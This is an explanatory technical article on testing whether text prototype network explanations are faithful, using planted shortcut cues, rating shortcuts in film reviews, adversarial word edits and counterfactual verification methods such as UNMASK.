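# Testing text prototype networks with planted shortcuts and adversarial word edits

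## How a text prototype network decides and what its explanation claims

A text prototype network is a neural classifier that encodes a text as a vector, measures how similar that vector is to learned reference vectors called prototypes, and computes a score for each class from the similarities. Each prototype should represent a group of similar training texts. Because people can't read vectors, the explanation shows the training texts nearest to the prototypes that mattered most. These texts are called the prototypes' displayed neighbours. For a restaurant review, the explanation is a short list of training reviews, and it implies that the new review got its label because it resembles them.

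In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), Li, Liu and colleagues introduced the architecture for images. They wanted an alternative to post hoc explanation, in which a separate method interprets a finished model and can produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one prediction. A prototype network computes its answer from the same similarity scores it shows the user. Later researchers added prototype layers to pretrained language models to classify reviews, encyclopedia entries and news.

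To test such an explanation, a tester can plant a misleading pattern in the data and check whether the prototypes reveal it, or edit a few words and check whether the prototypes change when they should. How to interpret the result depends on what the model computes and what it displays.

### One review, step by step

Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, published the arithmetic for one short review: "I really like the good food and kind service here." Their network, Proto-Trex, had ten prototypes and learned from Yelp reviews. Its encoder, a pretrained sentence model called SBERT, turns the review $x$ into a single vector $f(x)$. The prototype layer computes the cosine similarity between $f(x)$ and each prototype $p_j$, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors and reaches 1 when they point the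 same way. A linear layer then multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the products. With $m$ prototypes, the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{c,j}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),p_j\big).$$

One term of this sum, a similarity times its weight, is the contribution of one prototype. For the review above, the four largest contributions were these:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution | Content of the displayed neighbour |
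|---|---|---|---|---|
| P8 | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 | A hidden gem in Mandalay, good times with friends |
| P4 | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 | Delicious food, great service |
| P6 | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 | A welcoming place, great food and service |
| P2 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 | High quality, amazing and prompt service |

Finally, a softmax function turns the class scores into probabilities:

$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(s_c(x))}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_k(x))}.$$

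With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 points gives the higher-scoring class a probability of about 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives it about 0.98.

P8 contributes most to this prediction because its weight is so large, even though it is the least similar of the four prototypes and its displayed neighbour mentions neither food nor service. The top-k prototypes, meaning the k prototypes shown for one prediction, therefore depend on the ranking. Sorting by contribution puts P8 first, while sorting by similarity puts it behind the other three and might drop it from the list. The four contributions total 8.77. The remaining six prototypes contribute at most 0.92 each, but together they could contribute up to 5.5 points that the reader never sees.

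Some models feed distances into the linear layer instead of similarities. Li and colleagues used the squared distance $\lVert f(x)-p_j\rVert^2$, so a close match gives a small number and a prototype supports a class through a negative weight. In their simplest case, with one prototype per class and a weight of −1 between each prototype and its own class, the nearest prototype decides the label. *PROTOTEX* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) also uses squared distances, in a model that detects propaganda in sentences from news articles. The model rescales the distances by instance normalisation before the linear layer, so multiplying the raw distances by the weights does not give each prototype's real contribution. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) inverts the distance to obtain a similarity.

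### What the training losses ask for

Accuracy alone would not make the prototypes resemble anything, so training adds further terms to the objective. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, combine four of them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{ce}+\lambda_i\mathcal{L}_i+\lambda_c\mathcal{L}_c-\lambda_s\mathcal{L}_s.$$

The factors $\lambda$ set how much each term counts. Write $e_i=f(x_i)$ for the vector of the $i$-th of $n$ training texts, $y_i$ for its correct class and $d$ for the distance. The classification loss is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability:

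$$\mathcal{L}_{ce}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The clustering loss averages the distance from each training text to its nearest prototype. The interpretability loss averages the distance from each prototype to its nearest training text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{c}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\,d(p_j,e_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{i}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i}\,d(p_j,e_i).$$

The two look alike but prevent different failures. A prototype stranded in an empty region of the space leaves the clustering loss untouched as long as other prototypes serve the texts, whereas the interpretability loss rises. The separation loss is the average distance between pairs of prototypes. It enters with a minus sign, so training spreads the prototypes out and makes duplicates less likely:

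$$\mathcal{L}_{s}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{k<l}d(p_k,p_l).$$

"Separation" has a second meaning in this literature. Xie and colleagues use it for the distance between a text and the prototypes of the wrong classes. If $F_K(i)$ is the set of the $K$ wrong-class prototypes nearest to text $i$, their term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{sep}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in F_K(i)}\lVert e_i-p_j\rVert^2.$$

A companion term, the cohesion loss, pulls in the $K$ most distant prototypes of the correct class. Larger values of $K$ draw more prototypes towards the same texts. In the reported experiments, the share of prototypes with a displayed text of their own was highest at $K=1$ and fell sharply as $K$ grew.

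All of these terms depend only on labels and distances. If the encoder places a group of positive reviews close together because they all contain "9/10", a prototype in the middle of that group satisfies the losses as well as one that represents praise of the cooking.

The clustering and interpretability losses come from Li and colleagues, whose network also had a decoder that turned any prototype vector back into an image. They argued that a continuous decoder would turn two very close vectors into similar-looking images, so a prototype near a training example would have a meaningful picture. Das and colleagues left out the loss that trains such a decoder because it made training unstable. ProtoTEx therefore has to use the nearest training text to show what a prototype represents, and the continuity argument does not apply to that text.

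### Projection

Papers use "projection" for two operations that tie a prototype to a real training text. In the stronger one, training replaces the prototype vector with the vector of its nearest training text. Friedrich and colleagues do this for sentence-level prototypes, then retrain the linear layer to fit the new positions. Their SBERT version scored 80.05% on movie reviews, against 84.56% for the same encoder without prototypes, and 73.19% against 84.40% on toxic comments. They attribute part of the loss to projection. Replacement did not work for prototypes built from single words, so they used the weaker operation instead, which leaves the vector unchanged and labels it with its nearest neighbour.

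Xie and colleagues also use "projection" to mean labelling alone. They search only among training texts of the prototype's own class, so a prototype for positive reviews can never display a negative one, even if a negative one is closer. ProtoTEx has no projection step. After training, Das and colleagues rank the training texts by their distance from each prototype. Wei and Zhu (2025) compromise in *ProtoLens* by repeatedly moving each prototype during training towards the average of its three nearest candidate sentences, with a limited step if the prototype is far away.

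### Design choices that matter for testing

| | ProtoTEx | proto-lm | Proto-Trex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with a prototype | Whole input | Whole input, with tokens weighted by attention | Whole sentence, or small groups of words |
| Number of prototypes | 20 | 100 to 1,400 in the experiments | 10 |
| Bias in the last layer | Zero | None in the published formula | None |
| Tie to a class | One negative prototype, the rest positive | Equal number assigned to each class | Through the losses |
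| Displayed neighbour | Nearest training text | Nearest training text of the same class | Text that replaced the vector (sentence level) or nearest text (word level) |

A single vector for a whole text mixes everything in it, so a reader has to guess which part made the text resemble a prototype. The guess gets harder as texts get longer. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) gives the example of a ten-sentence review that complains about the wait, praises the food, complains about the waiter and ends with a verdict on the price. The paper's model, ProtoryNet, matches each sentence to a single prototype and feeds the sequence of matches into a recurrent network. Its score is therefore not a weighted sum, and the contribution formula above does not apply. ProtoLens extracts a separate span of the text for each prototype and runs a logistic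 regression on the similarities, so its score is still a weighted sum.

Smaller units narrow the search for a misleading word but do not end it. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a language model's vector for one word already contains information from the rest of the sentence, and that this information is hard to display. A match on "service" may therefore depend partly on a rating at the end of the sentence. The same caution applies to the attention weights in proto-lm, because the token vectors they weight also come from the language model.

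A bias term would add a fixed amount to a class score regardless of the prototypes. Das and colleagues set it to zero so that all information passes through the prototypes, although their early experiments showed no difference with or without it. The zero bias helps testers because the prototypes' contributions then add up exactly to the class score.

Tying prototypes to classes makes an explanation tidier. Proto-lm initially sets the weight between a prototype and its own class to 1, and its weights for the other classes to −0.5. Friedrich and colleagues clamp the weights so that a prototype can't count against a class. (Their printed formula, $\min(w,0)$, would keep only the negative weights, but the positive weights in the worked example suggest they meant $\max(w,0)$.) ProtoTEx has a single negative prototype because a sentence without propaganda is marked mainly by what it lacks. The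 negative examples gather around that prototype, so its displayed neighbours can do little to distinguish between reasons for a negative prediction.

The total number of prototypes also matters. Five prototypes are a quarter of ProtoTEx's total but half a percent of the total in a proto-lm model with 1,000, the size at which proto-lm's accuracy levelled off.

### Three links, and what "faithful by design" covers

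The explanation connects the words of the input to texts that a person can read, and it holds only if three links hold: the encoding link from the words to the vector, the scoring link from the vector through the prototypes to the class scores, and the display link from each prototype to its displayed neighbours.

Das and colleagues call their explanations "faithful by design" because a linear layer connects the prototypes directly to the prediction. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their argument is a good one for the scoring link, since anyone given the vector can recompute the score and see what each prototype added. Friedrich and colleagues offer experimental support. When they removed the top prototype for each movie review, accuracy fell from 80.05% to 69.66% with SBERT and from 84.57% to 49.91% with the language model GPT-2.

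Even here, the guarantee holds only for the full sum, not for a short list of prototypes. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show this with an invented image classifier that has five prototypes. Their weights are 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0 for the emperor penguin and 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15 for the royal penguin. An image with similarities 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2 scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, and its top prototype is a royal penguin's beak. A second image with similarities 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 has the same top prototype at the same strength but scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so a reader who sees only the top prototype gets the same explanation for opposite predictions.

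The linear layer offers no support for the encoding link, because it receives a finished vector that could have come from either the praise in a review or the rating at its end. Xie and colleagues concede that proto-lm cannot be more interpretable than the language model underneath. For this reason, Nareti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoSiTex*, call their model "semi-interpretable", with explanations that are faithful at the level of the prototypes but do not explain the whole decision. Experiments have shown the same weakness in image networks. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, found that crafted noise or JPEG compression artefacts could make the prototype explanation misleading. They describe a gap between similarity in the model's space and similarity in the input. A text encoder can likewise place two texts close together because of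 a feature that a reader would overlook.

In the display link, a displayed neighbour is an example of what a prototype responds to, but it doesn't identify the relevant feature. Das and colleagues illustrate ProtoTEx with a sentence about a "feeding frenzy" and a neighbour that contains "witch hunt". Both phrases are highlighted as propaganda, but the highlights did not come from the model. Real projection removes the distance between the prototype and its text, but the prototype could still be responding to the text's topic, tone, length or, if it has one, rating.

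Some newer systems have a language model write the label. Nareti and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise the common theme of a prototype's nearest text fragments. In *Prototype Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 names each prototype from summaries of its nearest contexts and from the output words it favours. The paper describes these names only as lightweight summaries of surface behaviour. A summary is easier to read than the fragments, but it may leave out a stray rating that they contain.

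People act on these explanations whether or not the links hold. In a study by Das and colleagues, participants without help correctly judged whether a sentence was propaganda 59% of the time. On sentences the model had misclassified, showing the ProtoTEx explanations lowered accuracy to 38%, and adding the model's prediction lowered it to 26%.

### Shortcuts, edits and the possible results

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but does not perform the task itself. A model trained on reviews with ratings in the text might learn to read the rating and ignore the rest of the review. The cue is the word or pattern the shortcut relies on, such as "9/10" in this example. A planted cue is one that the tester inserted.

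The decision basis of a prediction is the set of features whose removal would change the prediction. Suppose a model labels "The food was delicious, 9/10" positive. If deleting "9/10" turns the label negative while deleting "delicious" leaves it positive, the basis is the rating, regardless of which neighbours the model displays.

To make an adversarial edit, someone searches for a small change in wording that alters the model's output but is meant to keep the text's meaning. Sourati and colleagues give an example from an encyclopedia entry about Saint Eigrad. The attack shortened the first "Saint" to "St" and changed a later "saint" to "street", and the predicted class changed from Agent, which covers people, to Place. Replacing "saint" with "street" hardly keeps the meaning, which is a common problem with such attacks. The top two prototypes also changed, from two whose nearest texts were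 about agents to two whose nearest texts were about places. An explanation shift is a measured change of this kind in the top-k prototypes or their contributions.

Prototypes successfully reveal a planted cue when their displayed neighbours share it visibly enough for a reader to suspect the shortcut. After an adversarial edit, the prototypes may shift with the prediction, as they did for Saint Eigrad. The reader then learns which groups of texts the edited input now resembles, but not which word caused the shift.

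The words behind a decision may also change while the prototypes stay the same. One review can be classified as positive because of "delicious" and an edited version because of "9/10", and if the encoder places both near the same prototypes, the two explanations are identical. This is more likely when the prototypes are coarse, and Sourati and colleagues observed that the texts nearest their prototypes had mostly the class label in common. In another of their examples, replacing "Diocese of Barra" with "Bishop of Barra" changed neither the predicted class nor the top two prototypes. They attribute the unchanged prediction to the unchanged prototypes, but we cannot tell from the prototypes alone whether the prediction depended on the same words before and after the edit.

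## Planting a cue and proving that the model uses it

The displayed neighbours can look the same whether a network relied on the praise in a review or on its "9/10". A person can't tell which it used by judging which words ought to matter, because the network may have learned to use other words. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) likewise points out that, with real data, nobody can define the correct heatmap for an image classifier in advance, because it depends on what the trained model uses.

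Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, faced the same problem with salience methods, which score each word of an input by its importance to the prediction. When they applied four common methods to the same sentence and classifier, one gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, another gave it a middling score, and the other two gave it the lowest. Earlier researchers had judged such methods against human reasoning, gradients or simpler stand-in models, and had reached conflicting recommendations. Bastings and colleagues instead planted a cue, so they knew the right answer before looking at any explanation.

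The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which exists only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Planting a cue creates only the correlation, so the tester still has to prove that the model uses the cue.

### The protocol, step by step

The tester first decides what kind of cue to plant. Bastings and colleagues used three kinds, built from invented tokens written as #0 and #1. In each made-up example below, the sentence is a complaint, but the cue makes the label positive.

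| Cue type | Rule | Example with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | #1 means positive, #0 means negative | The plot #1 drags |
| Token in context | #1 means positive and #0 negative, but only if a third special token is also present | The contoken plot #1 drags |
| Ordered pair | #1 before #0 means positive, #0 before #1 means negative | The #1 plot drags #0 |

The two-token cues imitate ratings. In "3 out of 10", the 3 alone does not indicate a bad review, and the order and closeness of the words matter. Planting more than one type of cue helps, because success on the simplest may not carry over to the others. One salience method always ranked the single-token cue first in an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. On long film reviews with the token-in-context cue, the method's precision fell to 0.35.

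Next, the tester adds synthetic examples to a real dataset. For the ordered pair, Bastings and colleagues drew a text at random, inserted the two tokens in random order at random positions no more than 50 tokens apart, and replaced the label according to their order. They repeated this until the dataset was 20% larger, so that one text in six was synthetic. They did not tune this figure, but wanted enough synthetic texts for the model to learn the cue without doing worse on ordinary ones.

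Because the new label doesn't depend on the original text, about half of the synthetic examples in a balanced dataset have a label that doesn't match their wording. For example, a glowing review with #0 before #1 is labeled negative.

For the two-token cues, Bastings and colleagues also inserted a single special token into some of the original texts without changing the labels. This keeps the model from treating every text with a special token as a separate kind of data.

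The tester then trains two models of the same architecture, one on the mixed data and one on the original data. Both should score about the same on the original test set. The tester also runs them on a fully synthetic test set, in which every text contains the cue and every label follows it. The model trained with the cue should score close to 100%, and the model trained without it should do no better than chance.

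Bastings and colleagues ran this check on nine combinations of dataset and cue. The datasets were single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews from IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. BERT, a pretrained language model often used as a text encoder, scored at least 99.7% on every synthetic test and 99.91% on average. The LSTM scored at least 99.8%. All the models trained without the cue scored 50%. On the original test sets, learning the cue lowered scores by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three cue types.

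The 50% matters as much as the 99.7%. It shows that nothing else in the texts helps to predict the planted labels, so the high score must come from the cue. If a model follows the cue on a share $a$ of the texts and is right half the time on the rest, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=a+\frac{1-a}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=2\cdot\text{accuracy}-1.$$

An accuracy of 99.7% means that the model followed the cue on about 99.4% of the texts, while an accuracy of 80% would mean that it followed the cue on only 60% of them.

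This proof is strongest when the cue and the wording disagree. If a review is positive and its planted cue also means positive, deleting the cue may change nothing, because the praise is enough to produce the same label. In that case, the decision doesn't depend on the cue, even if the model has learned it perfectly, and an explanation that shows only praise isn't clearly wrong. Texts in which the two conflict make a fairer test. Bastings and colleagues found very similar results when they built synthetic test sets in which the cue always reversed the original label.

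### Cues that look like ordinary text

Readers would easily notice "#1" in a displayed neighbour, so to test whether they can spot a realistic cue, the tester needs one that blends in.

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) deleted the word "honestly" from their data, then reinserted it with a probability that depended on the label. In Yelp reviews, the probability was 0% for one star, 25% for two, 50% for three, 75% for four and 100% for five. Multiplying these probabilities by a factor below 1 weakens the cue. The labels still match the text, so a model can do well by reading the review, and 50% accuracy is no longer the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues instead built a second test set with the probabilities reversed. BERT's accuracy fell from 63.4% on the normal test set to 36.4% on the reversed one. On a task with four emotions, it fell from 91.4% to 20.3%.

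A fall in accuracy shows that the cue misled the model, but with more than two classes it doesn't show that the model predicted the cue's class. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), which plants textures in images, therefore also reports how often the model predicts the cue's class when cue and object conflict. Another image study, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), planted cues that matched the class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 and added a test set with random cues. Both measures would work for text. The random test estimates how much accuracy the model loses when the cue is uninformative, while the reversed test measures how badly the cue can mislead it.

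A cue can be a category of words rather than one fixed word. Zhou and colleagues also opened reviews with a sentence naming the country or city where the reviewer was writing, with countries more common at high ratings. The test set used names absent from training, yet BERT's accuracy still fell from 65.0% to 38.1% on the reversed test. A prototype for such a cue could have displayed neighbours that mention Austria, Peru and Japan, and the reader would have seen no word in common.

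In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) chose cues that are even harder to see. They inserted neutral adjectives that had been equally common in positive and negative reviews, replaced people's names with six common first names, or left male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones.

### Adapting the protocol to a prototype network

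Bastings and colleagues tested ordinary classifiers. The changes below are reasoning from how prototype networks work, not published results.

The choice of token depends on how much of the encoder the tester trains. ProtoTEx, the propaganda detector by Das and colleagues, trains all of it. Training alternates between moving the prototypes towards the training texts and updating the encoder and the last layer together, so the encoder can learn what a new token means. A frozen encoder cannot learn this, because its vector for an invented token would stay at an arbitrary starting value, or its tokeniser would split "#0" into a familiar symbol and a familiar digit. An existing word is therefore safer with a frozen encoder. Bastings and colleagues allow existing words if the data contain no counterexamples. Deleting the word everywhere before planting it, as Zhou and colleagues did with "honestly",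 guarantees that there are none.

Even a familiar word may move a frozen encoder's vector too little. Let $\delta$ be the change in the vector when the tester inserts the cue into a text $x$:

$$\delta=f(x_{\text{cue}})-f(x).$$

Take the simplest network from the previous section, with squared distances, one prototype per class and a weight of −1 between each prototype and its own class. Expanding the squares shows that the cue changes the gap between the positive and the negative score by

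$$2\,\delta\cdot(p_{\text{pos}}-p_{\text{neg}}).$$

The cue therefore matters only to the extent that the two prototypes differ along the direction it pushes the vector. Training can move the prototypes apart in that direction, but it can't increase $\delta$ while the encoder stays frozen. One extra word may barely change the vector of a 230-token review, which is roughly the IMDB average length.

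A quick check is to fit a linear classifier to the frozen vectors and see whether it can detect the cue. *Early Cue Precision* uses such classifiers on images and notes that they show how easily a classifier can learn a shortcut from a fixed representation, not how the encoder learned that representation. If the classifier fails, the tester needs shorter texts or a stronger cue.

The frequency of the cue has to suit the number of prototypes. If the $m$ prototypes divided the training texts evenly, a cue present in a share $q$ of the texts would take up about $mq$ prototypes. With the 20% enlargement and a single-token cue for each of two labels, each cue appears in one text in twelve. That gives 0.8 prototypes in a network with 10, 1.7 in a network with 20 and 83 in a network with 1,000. When $mq$ is below 1, the texts with the cue will probably share a prototype with other texts, so the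 network could use the cue without a prototype that stands for it. A tester checking whether the display works at all should begin with $mq$ well above 1 and then lower the frequency.

Real networks don't divide texts evenly among their prototypes, and ProtoTEx is an extreme case, with 19 prototypes for the positive class and one for the negative. Its training set has about 14,900 sentences, and the 35% that contain propaganda form the positive class. If we added planted texts equal to 20% of the training set and labeled half of them positive, that half would make up about 22% of the positive class, enough for roughly 4 of its 19 prototypes. The planted negative texts would have to share one prototype with every other negative sentence. A cue for the positive class is therefore the fairer test of this model's display.

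Because of the same imbalance, planted texts would make up only 13% of the negative class, so the presence of a special token would be evidence of propaganda, whatever the order of the pair. Drawing the planted labels in the original class proportions prevents this. The chance level is then no longer 50%, and the tester has to compare the control with random guessing in those proportions.

The control should be the same prototype network trained without the cue, with the same number of prototypes, losses and projection step. A plain classifier with the same encoder, trained on the planted data, is a useful second control. If it learns the cue and the prototype network does not, the prototype layer is probably the obstacle. If neither learns it, the encoder is more likely the cause. The synthetic test should come after projection, since replacing the prototype vectors can change what the network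 uses. Bastings and colleagues report one run of each model, but several are advisable here because ProtoTEx's prototypes start from random positions, and the cue may get a prototype in only some runs.

### Ratings in film reviews

Planted cues prove that a test works, but the shortcuts that cause problems are already in the data. The best-documented example in sentiment classification is the numeric rating that some IMDB reviewers include in their reviews.

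Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, found a classifier relying on numerical ratings in reviews while they were looking for the smallest edit that reverses a prediction. Their method masks the words that most influence the classifier and has a language model refill the gaps until the label changes. In one enthusiastic review, replacing "7/10" with "4/10" made the prediction negative, although all the praise remained. The classifier was 95.9% accurate on the test set, so its accuracy did not reveal the shortcut.

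To see whether this pattern was general, they examined the 902 reviews in which the method had changed at most 5% of the words. Among the tokens the method removed much more often than their frequency would predict, "4/10" ranked first for edits towards a positive label, and "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" ranked highest for edits towards a negative one.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues then manipulated the ratings directly. They trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 others that each contained a rating.

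| Change to the rating | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Remove it | 9% |
| Replace a rating $r$ with $10-r$ | 34% |
| Set it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

Inverting the rating changed more predictions than removing it (34% versus 9%) because the rest of the review usually supports the same label as the original rating. That text is usually enough to preserve the prediction when the rating is removed, but an inverted rating contradicts it. By the definition of a decision basis, the rating belonged to the basis in only 9 of the 100 reviews, although a false rating would have overridden the text in many more. A tester who only deletes suspected cues will therefore underestimate a shortcut when the remaining text supports the same label.

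The difference between 34% and 38% is only four reviews and may be due to chance. If it is real, this is likely because subtraction turns a 6 into a 4, while the last manipulation always uses an extreme value.

Any edit can change a model's prediction, so a flip rate needs a baseline. In a separate experiment on hateful tweets, Pezeshkpour and colleagues flipped 1.8% of predictions by masking random tokens, compared with 33.3% by masking "white" and 13.6% by masking "you". Tweets are far shorter than film reviews, and one missing token should matter less in a longer text. The 9% flip rate for removed ratings is therefore unlikely to come just from deleting a token.

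### From a correlation to proven use: UNMASK

People found the rating shortcut by reading the edits and noticing a pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this search and, more importantly for testing, distinguishes a pattern that predicts the label in the data from one that the model depends on. Its main example is natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither.

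GPT-4o, a language model, first reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as "the second sentence contains *no*, *not* or *never*". Running the code on the whole sample shows exactly which texts have the pattern. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 examples. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

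A statistical filter then tests each pattern for association with a label. The odds ratio compares the odds of a label among texts with the pattern to the odds among texts without it. A pattern passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and the association is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It must pass again on a separate 30% of the examples. Ravuru and Srivastava keep the ten best patterns, giving equal weight to the strength of the association, the share of the label's texts that have the pattern, and the share of texts with the pattern that have the label.

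Up to this point, the trained classifier has played no part. The next step looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often there than on texts without the pattern, it may be relying on it. The excess could still have another cause, so the last step intervenes. GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without seeing the intended one. For each accepted pair of an original $x_j$ and its rewritten version $x_j^{\mathrm{cf}}$, the shift in the probability of the associated label $y_k$ is

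$$\Delta p_j=P(y_k\mid x_j^{\mathrm{cf}})-P(y_k\mid x_j).$$

A pattern counts as used if the average shift is a drop of more than 3 percentage points and is significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test. The procedure needs only the classifier's predictions, so it would work on a prototype network without changes.

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained relative, used six, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. Four of the patterns show how little the odds ratio reveals about use:

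| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average shift for BERT, in points | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "there", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

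The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed verification on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee use, and they regard the result as consistent with a model that ignores the pattern. However, the data do not settle whether the models use it. The average shift was about as large as for patterns that passed, but only 27 pairs were available, and by their own calculation a test of that size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting such an effect. Better evidence for their claim is that RoBERTa did not respond to three patterns that BERT used, with shifts below the 3-point threshold in every run.

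On sentiment, the procedure found no shortcuts. Five patterns from the short film-review sentences and eight from IMDB had enough texts to test, and BERT's average shifts were 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since the patterns were lists of words like "superb" and "terrible", which are what the task is about. The shifts are also small because a review that loses "superb" and remains positive still has plenty of other praise for the model to use.

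The zero result doesn't show that IMDB classifiers are free of shortcuts, because none of the ten IMDB patterns involves a rating. GPT-4o may never have proposed one, or a filter may have dropped it. The ranking favours patterns that occur in many reviews, so it would place ratings lower because only some reviewers include them. Verification can test only the patterns that discovery has found, and discovery leaves out those that are hard to express in a short piece of code, such as topic or style.

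A model can also be shown to use a pattern that isn't a shortcut. On a dataset of toxic comments, both models used all ten patterns, and the largest effect, a fall of about 67 points for BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, just as praise is part of what makes a review positive. The procedure shows which patterns a model depends on, but a person has to decide whether they are legitimate evidence for the task.

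### When the proof fails

A model may not learn the planted cue. According to *Navigating Shortcuts*, a model is more likely to learn a cue if the cue is simpler than the real features, if it predicts the label with less noise, or if the model has enough parameters to memorise the exceptions. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a classifier designed to select relevant sentences almost completely ignored the country and city names that misled BERT. If a prototype network hasn't learned the cue, prototypes that don't show it are correct, and a tester who didn't check whether the network uses the cue would report a fault that doesn't exist.

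Partial learning is harder to handle. A network that scores 80% on the synthetic test follows the cue on some texts but not on others. The tester can swap the cue for its opposite in each text and keep only the texts where the predicted label changes. For these texts, the tester knows what the explanation should show.

An edit may also change the meaning of the text, so a changed prediction could be correct. Inserting "#1" adds no meaning, but changing "7/10" to "4/10" alters what the reviewer said. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the rating an artefact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from the prose, but someone who wants to know whether the reviewer liked the film might welcome a model that uses the score. The tester should decide before the experiment whether the task allows the model to use the cue.

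Automatic rewriting carries a similar risk. A reviewer audited 100 of UNMASK's accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label. The failures included changing "never" to "rarely". For language inference, 45 out of 50 kept the correct label. If each of the five failures had reduced the original label's probability from 1 to 0, they would have produced an average shift of 10 points, which is within the range of the measured effects. That is a worst case, since the reviewer judged all five borderline. RoBERTa also received the same rewrites as BERT, and its output hardly changed for three of the patterns, which would be odd if changes of meaning had caused BERT's shifts on them.

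Finally, the model may use something that accompanies the cue. UNMASK removes patterns together when several occur in the same text, so the measured shift is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. In a stricter test on toxic comments that removed one pattern at a time, the effect of interjections on BERT was no longer significant. Patterns can also be near-copies of one another. Three of the ten patterns for language inference measure word overlap, so the nine that BERT used amount to fewer than nine separate shortcuts.

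Planting a cue can introduce other features that occur with it. Zhou and colleagues had Llama 2, a language model, rewrite reviews in a formal or casual style, and they note that it sometimes cut texts short or added irrelevant material. If that happened more often in one style, a classifier could rely on these errors instead of the style. With simple cues, the tester can check each part of the rule. If the cue is an ordered pair of tokens, reversing the pair should reverse the predicted label, and when only one of the tokens is present, the prediction should depend on the wording of the review. If the network reacts to the single token, it has learned a different cue from the planted one, and the tester should judge its prototypes against the cue it learned.

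## Checking whether the displayed prototypes reveal the cue

After showing that the network uses the planted cue, the tester checks whether the prototypes behind the affected predictions display it.

### Where a learned cue can end up

The class scores depend on a text only through its similarities to the prototypes, so a cue that changes a prediction must change at least one of those similarities. With two classes, inserting the cue into a text $x$ changes the gap between the positive and the negative score by

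$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}(w_{+,j}-w_{-,j})\Big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x_{\text{cue}}),p_j\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x),p_j\big)\Big].$$

Each term is the part of the cue's effect that passes through one prototype. If the tester averages each prototype's term over many texts, the prototypes with the largest averages are the ones whose displayed neighbours should contain the cue.

In the clearest outcome, one prototype accounts for most of the effect, and most of its displayed neighbours contain the cue. *Prototype Language Models* shows that surface patterns can get their own prototypes in a system that predicts the next word. One of its prototypes responds to the start of a web address, and another to phrases such as "For more information, please". These examples don't show how often surface patterns get their own prototypes, because the researchers favoured prototypes whose neighbours and predicted words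 visibly matched. The system also has 16,384 prototypes and has to predict web addresses, whereas a sentiment classifier may have only 10 prototypes in total.

The effect can also come from many prototypes that each respond weakly to the cue. In the same next-word system, a keyword search linked 86 prototypes to sexual content. Suppressing prototypes found this way lowered the average explicit-content rating given by another model from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2. If a classifier spread a cue this widely, a list of its top five prototypes would show only a small part of the effect.

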